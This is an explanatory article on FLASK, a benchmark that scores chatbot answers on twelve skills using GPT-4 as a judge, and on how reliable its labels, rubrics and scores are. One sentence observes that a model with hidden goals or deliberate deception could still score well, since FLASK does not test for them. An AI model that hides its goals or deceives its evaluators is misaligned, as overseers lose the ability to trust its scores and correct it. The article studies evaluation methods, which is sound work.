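# FLASK: scoring language models skill by skill

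## What FLASK measures and how it labels each instruction

FLASK (Fine-grained Language Model Evaluation based on Alignment Skill Sets) is a method for evaluating the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A team at KAIST, a research university in South Korea, released it in July 2023 and presented the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Many evaluations at the time gave each answer one overall score. FLASK instead labels each test instruction with the three skills it most needs, from a list of twelve, and an evaluator scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each of those three.

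Chatbots of this kind do what researchers call instruction following, which means responding to requests that users type in ordinary language. Developers usually get this behaviour by taking a model that has learned to continue text and training it further on requests paired with good responses. The chatbot's responses are hard to grade because a request, such as one to explain photosynthesis, can have many acceptable answers, and answers can be good or bad in different ways.

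In 2023 researchers mostly compared chat models using either benchmarks or overall preference. Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions with automatic marking, such as GSM8K for school mathematics or TruthfulQA for common misconceptions. A program checks the final answer or measures how many words the response shares with a reference answer supplied with the question. For overall preference, a person picks the better response or gives each one a single score. Because people are slow and expensive, many teams used a judge model instead, which is a language model that scores other models' responses. To test whether a judge can replace people, researchers have both score the same responses and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly and around 0 when they have no such relation.

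Ye, Kim and colleagues (2023) argued in *FLASK* that neither approach showed why a response was good or bad. A benchmark typically tests one ability, while a real request requires several. An overall score combines these abilities without showing how the response did on each, so a 3 out of 5 could mean a well-written wrong answer or a correct answer that is hard to follow. The two approaches also gave conflicting results. Several teams had trained open models, whose weights anyone can download, on the outputs of proprietary models, and reported from preference scores that the open models had almost caught up. Other researchers ran benchmarks on such models and found them well behind. Ye and colleagues took this conflict as a sign that a single metric was too coarse, and that a fixed set of metrics would also be inadequate because different instructions require different abilities.

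### Four abilities, twelve skills

The team started from a list of skills that Anna Rogers and colleagues had drawn up in 2021 for question answering and reading comprehension, and rearranged it for chat models. The result has four broad abilities, each with two to four skills. Team FLASK (2023) also posted the skill definitions on the project's web page. In shortened form they are:

| Ability | Skill | What the evaluator looks for |
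|---|---|---|
| Logical Thinking | Logical Robustness | Reasoning without contradictions that also holds in edge cases |
| Logical Thinking | Logical Correctness | A correct final answer, where the instruction has one |
| Logical Thinking | Logical Efficiency | No redundant steps; for code, attention to running time |
| Background Knowledge | Factuality | Accurate and relevant facts, with evidence or a source |
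| Background Knowledge | Commonsense Understanding | A sound grasp of how the everyday world works, including space |
| Problem Handling | Comprehension | A response that meets the instruction's explicit and implicit requirements |
| Problem Handling | Insightfulness | Original ideas or interpretations |
| Problem Handling | Completeness | Enough breadth and detail |
| Problem Handling | Metacognition | Awareness of the model's own limits, and openness about uncertainty |
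| User Alignment | Readability | Clear structure and coherence |
| User Alignment | Conciseness | No unnecessary information |
| User Alignment | Harmlessness | No bias by gender, race, ethnicity or religion; nothing that could lead to physical harm |

The "alignment" in FLASK's name means serving the user's instruction well. This is much narrower than its usual meaning in AI safety, which is whether a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, including when nobody is checking. Of the twelve skills, only Harmlessness concerns safety. Metacognition comes close to honesty because it rewards a model for admitting what it cannot do. But FLASK doesn't test for hidden goals or deliberate deception, so a model with either could still score well.

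Some of the skills conflict. More detail helps Completeness but can easily hurt Conciseness, so whether a long answer gains or loses depends on which of the two the instruction is labeled with. The choice of labels, which is made before scoring, therefore has a large effect on FLASK's results.

### Where the instructions come from

Each test instance consists of an instruction, a reference answer and labels. Ye and colleagues collected 1,740 instances from 122 existing English datasets. To keep the set varied, they took at most 20 instances from any dataset built around a single task. If a dataset had questions but no instructions, they wrote the instructions by hand. They also dropped very long inputs.

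The 122 datasets contribute unevenly to the set. The largest contributor, with 252 instances, is Self-Instruct, a multi-task collection of instructions. Another 472 instances come from collections associated with three 2023 chat models, WizardLM, Koala and Vicuna. Together, these four sources supply more than two-fifths of the instances. The other datasets are much smaller, often with nine or ten instances each, and range from financial arithmetic and contract reading to haiku and chess. Twenty instances are jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules.

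Some of the source datasets had no reference answers, so the team used GPT-4's responses instead. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was also FLASK's default judge. For part of the test set, it therefore chose the relevant skills, wrote the reference answer, and scored the responses. This could raise the scores of responses that resemble GPT-4's. Ye and colleagues reported from preliminary experiments that the judge used the reference answer without relying on it completely. That is somewhat reassuring, but an informal observation is weak evidence against such a bias.

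All the instructions are in English and text-only. They are also single-turn (the user asks once and the model answers once) and zero-shot (the prompt contains no worked examples). FLASK therefore doesn't cover much of what people do with chatbots, such as correcting a misunderstanding in a later message. Ye and colleagues left conversations, other languages and images to future work.

### The three labels

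*FLASK* (2023) labels every instance with a set of skills, a subject domain and a difficulty level. In the released code, GPT-4 assigns the domain first, then the skills, then the difficulty, each in a separate pass.

To label skills, GPT-4 receives the instruction, the reference answer and descriptions of all twelve skills, and picks the three that matter most for a good response. When the team first let GPT-4 choose any number of skills, it attached Readability and Comprehension to nearly every instruction. Those labels were reasonable, but they didn't help tell instructions apart. Limiting the choice to three fixed this, though Comprehension remained the most common label. Harmlessness and Metacognition were the rarest, so averages for those two skills are based on the fewest instances.

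GPT-4 also had a position bias, meaning that a skill's place in the list affected whether GPT-4 picked it. The team therefore shuffled the skills for each instance. This prevents any skill from being favored across the whole test set for being at the top of the list, though it doesn't make any single choice more accurate.

FLASK scores a response only on the top three skills for its instance, so doing badly on any other skill doesn't lower its scores. If GPT-4 labels a history question with Factuality, Comprehension and Completeness, a rambling answer isn't marked down for Conciseness.

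The domain label places the instance in one of ten subjects: Humanities, Language, Culture, Health, History, Natural Science, Math, Social Science, Technology or Coding. The team adapted these from Wikipedia's categories and divided them into 38 sub-domains. Some of the placements are debatable. For instance, psychology falls under Humanities, and agriculture and marketing fall under Technology.

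Difficulty has five levels, which the team defined by how much knowledge an instruction requires. Ye and colleagues chose this definition because difficulty otherwise depends so much on who is judging it. GPT-4 saw a description and an example for each level:

| Level | Knowledge required | Example topic for GPT-4 | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple lifestyle | None from formal schooling | The name for a second-year college student | 388 |
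| 2. Advanced lifestyle | A well-known concept that takes some explaining | The US president when Bill Clinton was born | 276 |
| 3. Formal education | Background knowledge of the subject | The Founders' main objective in 1787 | 437 |
| 4. Major level | What a student majoring in the field would know | A terminally ill patient's first reaction, according to Kübler-Ross | 429 |
| 5. Expert level | Professional or uncommon specialist knowledge | The manslaughter case against a night-club manager after a fatal pier collapse | 170 |

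The scale's mathematics examples range from a line of arithmetic to proving a theorem about Fourier series, and its coding examples range from printing "Hello World" to solving an algorithm problem with many edge cases.

The counts in the table add up to 1,700, but the paper's main text gives 1,740. The appendix also describes 1,700 instances from 120 datasets. An earlier version of the paper used those figures throughout, so the appendix probably wasn't updated. The appendix counts 170 instances at level 5, the highest difficulty, but FLASK-Hard, the team's subset of the most difficult instances, which it scored with extra checklists, has only 89. The likely reason is that the team kept only the level-5 instances that already had a reference answer, as it did in the earlier version, where 65 remained.

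The contents of FLASK-Hard also raise a doubt about the difficulty labels. Its largest source, with nine instances, is a set of chess puzzles that ask for checkmate in one move. Another four instances come from a task about recognising handwritten digits drawn in keyboard characters. Neither task requires professional expertise, and a child could do the second, but both are awkward for a program that receives only text. In cases like these, GPT-4 seems to have labelled how hard the task is for a language model. That is sensible to measure, but it doesn't match the definition GPT-4 was given.

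### How far the labels can be trusted

Ye and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels on 200 instances as part of the study in which people scored model responses. The labelers were ten KAIST students whose majors ranged from computer science to economics and chemistry. Three of them reviewed each instance, seeing the instruction, the reference answer and four models' responses. They accepted or rejected the domain label, assigned their own difficulty level from 1 to 5, and could enter "N/A" instead of a score when a skill seemed irrelevant to the instruction.

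They accepted 95.22% of the skill labels and 81.32% of the domain labels. Their difficulty levels had a correlation of 0.774 with GPT-4's. The team judged this good enough to let GPT-4 label the whole set.

The difficulty figure is the most informative of these, because the labelers had to produce a rating of their own. The labelers agreed only moderately with one another about difficulty, scoring 0.540 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. A much closer match between GPT-4 and the labelers was therefore unlikely. However, the correlation would still be 0.774 if GPT-4 had rated every instance one level too high, and such a shift would change the subset that depends on which instances reach level 5.

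The 95.22% is weaker evidence than it looks. Accepting a suggested label is much easier than arriving at the same label independently, especially when several answers are plausible. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect with 410 annotators who tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted enough of them to change the overall distribution of tags. When the researchers graded the model against these assisted tags, its measured performance rose significantly.

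Seeing a model's labels first can sway experts too. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy specialists assign topics to interview transcripts about AI policy in India. When the experts worked unaided, only 44.0% of the model's topic labels matched theirs, and the model's labels covered 57.7% of the topics they had assigned. When the experts had seen the model's labels first, those figures were 71.4% and 79.5%. The study was small, with four experts and four transcripts, but the difference is large.

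However, in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators accepted suggested labels for tweets at a steady rate of around 70%, and the researchers concluded that people given good suggestions stay critical. The steady rate shows that trust didn't grow as the work went on, but the suggestions could still have swayed people from the start. FLASK's own labelers rejected nearly a fifth of the domain labels, so they were evidently not accepting every suggestion, and most of the skill labels are probably relevant. It is unknown how often a labeler starting from the bare list of twelve skills would have picked the same three, but the figure would almost certainly be below 95%.

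*Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, a later paper by Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), used a stricter check. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, wrote step-by-step solutions to 46,000 benchmark questions and named the skill behind each step. To test the labels, the researchers mixed the skills for a question with an equal number of irrelevant ones drawn at random, and asked other models to mark which were relevant. A model that approved everything would have approved the irrelevant skills too, but the checkers rarely did so, and they confirmed 94.1% of the genuine labels. In a smaller check of 640 skills, people marked 95.7% as relevant. This doesn't validate FLASK's labels, which came from an older model and a different list, but it makes a figure around 95% easier to believe.

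Neither check does much to detect missing skills. FLASK's labelers could remove a skill that didn't belong, but they had no way to add one that GPT-4 had overlooked. Moayeri and colleagues admitted that their own labels might be incomplete, and argued that this does little harm as long as the omissions are random. FLASK's omissions aren't random, because the cap always removes whatever GPT-4 ranks fourth or lower. A skill that often matters a little but seldom matters most will therefore be missing from many of the instances where it matters. When Moayeri and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list the relevant skills with no limit, it gave 6.32 per question on average. Those skills were much narrower than FLASK's, so the numbers aren't comparable, but a cap of three does look low.

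### Labels that age

Whether the Metacognition label fits an instruction depends on the model being tested, because an instruction can only test whether a model admits its limits if it asks for something that model can't do or can't know. Ye and colleagues based the label on what a text-only GPT-4 could not do, which made sense in 2023 but ties the label to that model. By October 2024, Moayeri and colleagues were comparing GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eleven benchmarks that combine images with text. A model with abilities that GPT-4 lacked may be able to do some of the Metacognition tasks, and it should then do them. But FLASK's scoring criteria for the skill give top marks to a response that declines and explains its limits, so a more capable model could lose points for doing the task correctly.

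Ye and colleagues expected the rest of the list to need revision as well, because researchers kept discovering new abilities in language models and future models might require different categories. An earlier version of the paper added that twelve skills might be too few in a specialised field. Broad categories can also hide differences between models. The three models tested by Moayeri and colleagues were within 0.4 percentage points of one another in overall accuracy, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. FLASK would probably put both tasks under Logical Correctness or Factuality, and its skill averages would blend them. The domain labels would show part of the difference if GPT-4 had put the instances in the right domains, since chemistry belongs to Natural Science and law to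 Social Science.

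## How FLASK scores a response

Once an instance has its labels, an evaluator can score any model's response to it. Human evaluators and judge models both use the instruction, the reference answer, the response and a rubric for each of the three skills. The rubrics describe what each score from 1 to 5 means. A judge model scores all three skills in a single call.

### One scoring call

Ye and colleagues wrote one prompt template for the whole test set and filled in the details for each response. The prompt asks GPT-4 to rate the response on the instance's three skills. It gives each skill's description and rubric, followed by the instruction, the reference answer and the response. GPT-4 has to comment on each skill before it writes any scores. It then returns the scores as a list that pairs each skill's name with a number, so that a program can read them.

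The comments come before the score because language models often do better when they write out their reasoning before answering. A model produces text in order, so comments written after the score could justify it but not affect it.

The judge scores one response per call instead of comparing two models' responses side by side. This avoids a known bias in head-to-head judging, where judges tend to favour the response shown first.

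The prompt also instructs GPT-4 to keep the scores "orthogonal", meaning that performance on one skill shouldn't affect the score for another. Its example is that "Efficiency of User Alignment" should not affect "Readability of User Alignment". FLASK's final list of skills doesn't include the first of these, so it is probably an old name for Conciseness that the team forgot to update.

### From scores to averages

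A model's score on a skill is its mean over the instances that carry that skill's label. For model *m* and skill *k*:

*S*(*m*, *k*) = (1 / *N*(*k*)) × Σ *s*(*m*, *i*, *k*)

Here *N*(*k*) is the number of instances with the label, and *s*(*m*, *i*, *k*) is the model's score for that skill on instance *i*. The sum runs over those instances. If a model gets 5, 4 and 2 on three Factuality instances, its Factuality average is 3.67. Every instance counts equally, whatever its difficulty. The code that Ye and colleagues released can also average by domain, or by skill within each difficulty level.

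Average scores can be used to compare two models on the same skill, because both models answered the same instructions and the judge used the same rubric. They can't be used to compare one model's skills with each other, because each skill has its own set of instructions and its own scale. All eight models in the paper's main results averaged above 4.5 on Readability and below 4 on Insightfulness, but this doesn't show that they were better at being clear than at being original. A 5 for Insightfulness is much harder to earn, since it requires surprising ideas that are hard to come up with, while a 5 for Readability requires a clear, well-organised response. Domain averages have a similar problem, because they pool whatever skills the instances in a domain happen to test.

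Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equally large, which is hard to defend for Harmlessness. A 1 means the response could lead to physical harm, while a 4 differs from a 5 only by a missing warning. A model that gets four 5s and a 1 averages 4.2, which beats a model that gets 4 every time, even though only the first model wrote something dangerous.

### What the rubrics reward

The team wrote the twelve rubrics by hand. Their wording matters most at the top of the scale, where it decides what a good response still has to do to get full marks. In shortened form, five of them read:

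| Skill | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Mostly accurate, but missing minor evidence or citations | Fully accurate, with reliable evidence or citations |
| Harmlessness | Free of bias, but silent about the risks of the request | Free of bias, avoids dangerous content and states the risks |
| Metacognition | Attempts an uncertain question and admits the uncertainty | Declines to answer and explains its limits |
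| Completeness | Detailed, but could use more examples | As much detail as possible, with several examples |
| Conciseness | Could use minor cuts | Nothing unnecessary |

Under the Factuality rubric, a correct answer without any support can't get a 5. The judge also receives a description of the skill, which the paper illustrates with an example that conflicts with the rubric. In that example, a user asks at what temperature water boils, and an answer that gives the correct figure without a source counts as factually correct. The rubric also rewards citations, which the judge can't look up because it has only the text in the prompt. A model that invents a plausible source may therefore outscore one that states the same fact without a source.

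Harmlessness has a similar extra requirement. A model that simply refuses a dangerous request scores a 4, and it must also explain the danger to get a 5. This favours models that habitually add warnings, which a user who already knows the risks may not find useful.

The scores reflect the conflict between Completeness and Conciseness. Across twelve models, Ye and colleagues found that longer average responses tended to go with higher Completeness scores (a correlation of 0.737) and lower Conciseness scores (−0.725).

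Some rubrics also fit certain tasks badly. The middle scores for Logical Correctness depend on how much effort it would take to fix an answer's errors. That makes sense for a computer program, but a chess move either gives checkmate or doesn't, so a judge has little basis for choosing a 3.

### A worked example

Ye and colleagues illustrated their scoring methods with a physics question about the minimum kinetic energy a proton needs to produce an antiproton, its antimatter counterpart. In the standard version of this problem, the moving proton hits a stationary one.

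An antiproton can only appear together with a new proton, so the collision must end with three protons and one antiproton. The moving proton has to supply the energy for the two new particles, but that isn't enough. It also brings momentum into the collision, and the particles must still carry that momentum afterwards, so some of the energy has to remain as motion. The minimum occurs when all four particles move off together at the same speed. If *m* is the proton's mass, *p* its momentum and *E* its total energy, conservation of energy and momentum then requires:

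(*E* + *mc*²)² − (*pc*)² = (4*mc*²)²

Since *E*² − (*pc*)² = (*mc*²)² for any proton, this simplifies to *E* = 7*mc*². The proton's rest energy is *mc*², so its kinetic energy is 6*mc*², or about 5.6 billion electronvolts (5.6 GeV).

This response is invented to show the scoring: "An antiproton must be created together with a proton. Each has a rest energy of 0.938 GeV, so the incoming proton needs at least 1.88 GeV of kinetic energy." The response is clear and gets the particle physics right, but it ignores momentum, so its answer is too low by a factor of three. The skill labels, subquestions and scores below are also invented.

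| Way of scoring | Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Quality of the response | 2 | Clear, but the answer is wrong |
| By skill | Comprehension | 5 | Answers the question that the user asked |
| By skill | Factuality | 3 | Accurate facts, but a relevant law is missing and there is no source |
| By skill | Logical Correctness | 2 | A serious error in the final answer |
| By checklist | Does it recognise that a new proton must accompany the antiproton? | 4 | As good as the reference answer |
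| By checklist | Does it conserve momentum as well as energy? | 1 | Momentum is missing |
| By checklist | Does it find that the particles move off together at the minimum? | 1 | Not considered |
| By checklist | Does it reach about 5.6 GeV? | 1 | Gives 1.88 GeV |

The overall score comes from a skill-agnostic prompt that the team used for comparison. It asks the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, write a short explanation, and give one number. A score of 2 doesn't show whether the model misread the question, didn't know the physics or reasoned badly. The explanation might show this, but a developer can't average 1,740 explanations. The skill scores narrow the problem to the answer and the knowledge behind it, and the checklist shows which step is missing.

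### Checklists for the most difficult instances

FLASK scores most instances only by skill, but uses checklists for FLASK-Hard, the 89 most difficult instances. Ye and colleagues thought a fixed rubric might not be reliable enough for such complex tasks. For each FLASK-Hard instance, the judge model drafted up to five subquestions, each tied to one of the instance's three skills. The team then removed duplicates and any subquestions unrelated to those skills. The evaluator comments on each subquestion and scores the response on it from 1 to 5.

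*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. Holistic rubrics give one overall verdict, analytic rubrics score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics consist of yes-or-no questions about minimal criteria. FLASK's skill rubrics are analytic. Its checklist questions are about as narrow as atomic ones but are still scored on the five-point scale. This causes some trouble, because the judge has to turn the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Does it reach about 5.6 GeV?" into a number.

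The scale for subquestions is also unusually strict. A response that is as good as the reference answer gets a 4, and only a better one gets a 5. When the question is whether the response found the right number, it can hardly improve on a correct reference, so a perfect answer to the antiproton question might get 4s throughout. Ye and colleagues noticed that responses to the same instances scored lower overall with checklists than with skill rubrics. They attributed this to the checklists' more specific requirements, but the wording of the scale is probably part of the reason too.

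A checklist's usefulness depends on its questions. The team described removing bad subquestions but not adding missing ones. If the judge's draft for the antiproton problem had left out momentum, the checklist would have omitted the step where people most often go wrong.

Ye and colleagues limited the checklists to the 89 instances of FLASK-Hard because of cost. Each instance needs an extra call to draft the subquestions and then a person to check them. FLASK-Hard needs at most 445 subquestions, but all 1,740 instances could need 8,700, so they left the full set to future work.

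Because FLASK-Hard is small, outliers can shift its averages, as the team acknowledged. For example, the published averages for Logical Robustness all match multiples of 1/13, which suggests that only thirteen instances carry that label. With thirteen instances, changing one response's score from 1 to 5 raises the average by 0.31.

### Are the three scores independent?

A judge asked for independent scores may not give them. In joint scoring, the judge scores several skills in one call, so it sees all three rubrics at once and can see its earlier comments as it writes each new one. Human graders have a related problem called the halo effect, where one general impression influences every score. A judge with a strong halo effect might mark the antiproton response down on Comprehension because the answer is wrong. FLASK's three scores would then be closer to one overall score repeated three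 times.

Researchers at Peking University and Tencent tested joint scoring on FLASK's data in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, published in August 2026. They had open models score responses twice, once for all three skills together and once in a separate call for each skill. If a judge treated the skills independently, the results would match. With Qwen3-32B, the largest judge in the study, 70.1% of the individual scores matched, and all three matched for 41% of responses. The reported average difference across all scores was 0.471 points on a five-point scale, which works out to about 1.6 points for each score that changed.

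In one example, Qwen3-14B scored a response to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. It gave the response 3 for Comprehension and 3 for Factuality when it scored the skills separately, but 4 and 2 when it scored them together. The total stayed the same, so an overall score might not have changed, but the skill profile did. The two scores also moved apart, whereas a halo effect would have pulled them together, so criteria can interfere with each other in ways other than halo.

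Other changes to the prompt had about as large an effect. Qwen3-32B's scores matched 70.3% of the time when the researchers reordered the same three skills, and 69.4% of the time when they added irrelevant criteria. This looks more like a general sensitivity to the prompt than like particular skills affecting one another's scores. The researchers ruled out random variation because each judge gave the same scores at least 98% of the time on repeated runs. However, their evaluations always took the model's most likely next word, and if the repeated runs did so too, that consistency is unsurprising.

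The team then trained the judges, when scoring several criteria in one call, to write the same analysis of each criterion as they would if they saw it alone. This raised Qwen3-32B's figures to 83.6% and 59%, so about two responses in five still had at least one score that depended on whether the judge scored the criteria together or separately.

These judges were not GPT-4, and their prompt had no reference answer to give them something fixed to compare against. It also doesn't appear to have asked for independent scores. GPT-4 with FLASK's own prompt may be steadier, but a larger model isn't necessarily a solution, since Qwen3-32B was no steadier on this data than the 8-billion-parameter version, which matched 72.0% of the time. Interference also affects FLASK's averages less than its individual scores if the shifts go in both directions and cancel out, though a consistent shift in one direction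 would remain in the average.

Scoring criteria in separate calls isn't always more accurate, either. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the researchers compared their judges with GPT-4.1. The untrained Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when scoring criteria separately (83.0% against 81.5%), but Qwen3-8B agreed more often when scoring them jointly (77.3% against 72.9%).

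Evidence on halo itself comes from essay grading. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve judge models grade student essays, and measured halo as the correlation among a judge's sub-scores that remained after a statistical model had accounted for the quality of the essays. An initial comparison, which set judges and people against each other on different essay collections, suggested that the judges had at least as much halo as trained human raters. Sunkavalli then compared eleven of the judges with two human raters on the same essays and traits, for two essay sets:

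| Essay set | Median judge | Highest judge | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone person. That comparison is reassuring, but people are not a very high standard here, and the judges' own figures are well above zero. Sunkavalli regards the question as unresolved, partly because the second comparison was added only after the result of the first was known. Also, unlike FLASK's judge, these judges could not write out reasons before scoring, which could have raised or lowered the amount of halo.

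Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found a much more extreme result in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that uses judge models to rank chatbots. Correlations were above 0.93 for most of the criteria, so the supposedly separate criteria had nearly collapsed into a single factor. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the stated criteria explained less than 10% of the variation in its overall verdicts. FLASK's skills can't all have collapsed in this way, since longer responses raise Completeness scores and lower Conciseness scores. But those two skills are the easiest pair to keep apart because their rubrics are opposites. Skills such as Logical Robustness and Logical Correctness could still overlap heavily, and some of that overlap would be real, because bad reasoning usually leads to wrong answers.

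The obvious remedy is to score each skill in its own call. When Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper judges on 125 essays, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also scored criteria separately by default, citing the risk of halo. When they repeated their tests scoring whole rubrics at once, using recent judges such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, their main conclusions about whether cheaper classifiers could replace such judges still held. That suggests joint scoring can be good enough for comparing systems, even if it changes individual scores.

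Scoring each skill in a separate call would increase FLASK's calls per model from 1,740 to 5,220. At the $0.06 per call that Ye and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in 2023, the cost of evaluating one model would rise from about $104 to at most $313. The increase would probably be smaller, because each call would contain one rubric instead of three and the judge would write only one comment.

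## How closely the scores agree with human judgement

Using GPT-4 as the judge only makes sense if it gives roughly the scores that people would. To check this, Ye and colleagues had the ten KAIST students who reviewed GPT-4's labels also score four models' responses to the same 200 instances, drawn at random from the test set. Two of the models were proprietary (GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and Google's Bard) and two were open (Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B). The students attended a one-hour tutorial and scored the responses without seeing the models' names. Each student handled 60 instances. With three labelers and three skills per instance, that makes at most 7,200 individual scores across the four models.

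GPT-4 took about 2 seconds and cost $0.06 per query, while a student labeler took 258 seconds and cost $1.30. At that speed, one labeler would need about 125 hours to score one model on the full test set. The team therefore used only GPT-4 for the full set, though it recommended using both GPT-4 and human labelers where possible.

The students and GPT-4 had different weaknesses as evaluators. The students chose middle scores more often than GPT-4 did, and the team thought that knowledge-heavy tasks such as judging code had tired them. On some skills, GPT-4 preferred GPT-3.5's style to Bard's, but the students did not.

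### Does scoring by skill improve the match?

The team reported several kinds of correlation with the human scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman correlation compares only their rank order. The first row below is for ROUGE-L, an older metric based on word overlap with the reference answer.

| Evaluator | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
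| ROUGE-L | 0.333 | 0.289 |
| GPT-3.5, one overall score | 0.360 | 0.450 |
| GPT-3.5, by skill | 0.424 | 0.449 |
| Claude, one overall score | 0.352 | 0.391 |
| Claude, by skill | 0.432 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4, one overall score | 0.641 | 0.673 |
| GPT-4, by skill | 0.680 | 0.732 |
| GPT-4, by skill, no reference answer | 0.516 | 0.566 |
| GPT-4, by skill, no comments before the scores | 0.634 | 0.683 |
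| GPT-4, by skill, no rubric | 0.646 | 0.696 |

Ye and colleagues concluded that finer scoring makes a judge more reliable. The GPT-4 figures do improve, but the design of the comparison favours FLASK. The students scored each skill separately, whereas the skill-agnostic judge gave only one score per response, which the team copied to every skill. If the students gave a response 5 for Readability and 2 for Logical Correctness, no single number could match both. In a fairer test, the students would also have given an overall score, and the team would have checked whether the average of GPT-4's skill scores predicted it better than GPT-4's own overall score did.

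Pooling the skills probably raises FLASK's correlation too. Readability scores are usually high and Insightfulness scores usually low, so a judge could get some correlation by following that pattern, without telling good responses from bad ones. Within individual skills, GPT-4's Pearson correlation with the students averages 0.67, or 0.71 without Readability.

FLASK reports no confidence intervals, and with only 200 instructions, a gain of 0.04 in Spearman correlation could be partly chance. Spearman correlation rose with all three judges, which is somewhat reassuring, but they all scored the same responses, so a quirk of the sample could have helped all three. Pearson correlation didn't improve with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

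Removing the reference answer lowered GPT-4's Spearman correlation with human judgement by 0.164, about four times as much as scoring by skill had raised it. Removing either the rubric or the comments lowered the correlation to about that of the skill-agnostic version, so naming the skills doesn't seem to be enough by itself to improve agreement.

Writing comments before scoring doesn't help every judge, though. In *LMUnit*, Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score responses against stated criteria and tested it on FLASK's human scores. Its Pearson correlation with them was 0.720 when it gave scores directly and 0.642 when it wrote out its reasons first. Further training on better reasons raised the second figure only to about 0.65. Comments may still help a person check a score, but FLASK's result for GPT-4 doesn't show that they make judges in general more accurate.

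### How much the labelers agreed with each other

The students' scores are themselves an imperfect standard. Ye and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the disagreement among raters who scored the same response, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were paired at random. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference between two scores. The students' overall alpha was 0.488, so they disagreed about half as much as random pairing would produce. The table also shows how well GPT-4's scores agreed across three runs, and how well the scores from GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 agreed with one another.

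| Skill | Labelers (alpha) | GPT-4 reruns (alpha) | Three judges (alpha) | GPT-4 and labelers (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Robustness | 0.569 | 0.854 | 0.339 | 0.780 |
| Logical Correctness | 0.730 | 0.925 | 0.488 | 0.896 |
| Logical Efficiency | 0.500 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.640 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.784 | 0.495 | 0.747 |
| Commonsense Understanding | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.468 | 0.816 |
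| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.803 | 0.481 | 0.575 |
| Insightfulness | 0.363 | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.587 |
| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.794 | 0.488 | 0.656 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.823 | 0.471 | 0.827 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.329 | 0.470 | 0.223 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.656 | 0.472 | 0.507 |
| Harmlessness | 0.552 | 0.738 | 0.481 | 0.755 |
| Overall | 0.488 | 0.835 | 0.471 | 0.732 |

The students agreed most on Logical Correctness, where there is often a right answer to check against, and barely agreed on Readability. The team attributed this to Readability being more subjective, which is plausible, but a narrow range of scores may also have contributed. If nearly every response gets a 4 or a 5, randomly paired scores would differ little, so even small differences between raters push alpha towards 0. The low agreement on Comprehension matters more in practice because Comprehension is the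 most common label in the test set.

Alpha and Pearson correlation measure different things, so comparing the last column with the first doesn't show whether GPT-4 agreed with the students better than they agreed with each other. Suppose a labeler gives four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The Pearson correlation is 1 because the scores rise together, but alpha is only 0.71 because the judge's score is always one point lower. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) made the same argument in *Judge's Verdict* with Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance. In their example, a judge that is consistently too harsh has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. GPT-4 could likewise rank FLASK responses much as people do and still be too generous or too strict.

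The students' disagreements also limit how high any judge's correlation with them can go. We can estimate this limit roughly by assuming that the human score for each response is the average of three labelers and that alpha is the reliability of one labeler. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the average a reliability of 3 × 0.488 / (1 + 2 × 0.488), or 0.74. Even a judge that matched the average of a very large group of similar labelers could only expect a correlation of about √0.74, or 0.86. GPT-4's 0.732 looks better against that limit than against 1. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.94 for Logical Correctness, where GPT-4 reached 0.896, and 0.48 for Readability, where it reached 0.223. The students' disagreements therefore explain some of GPT-4's poor result on Readability, but probably not all of it.

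### Consistent judges can still be wrong

GPT-4's three runs agreed with each other much more (alpha of 0.835) than the students did (0.488), but this doesn't make GPT-4 more accurate. The runs used the same model and prompt, so they shared any bias it had. If GPT-4 treated every invented citation as real, it would give those responses high Factuality scores each time. The students had different knowledge, so their mistakes were less likely to coincide.

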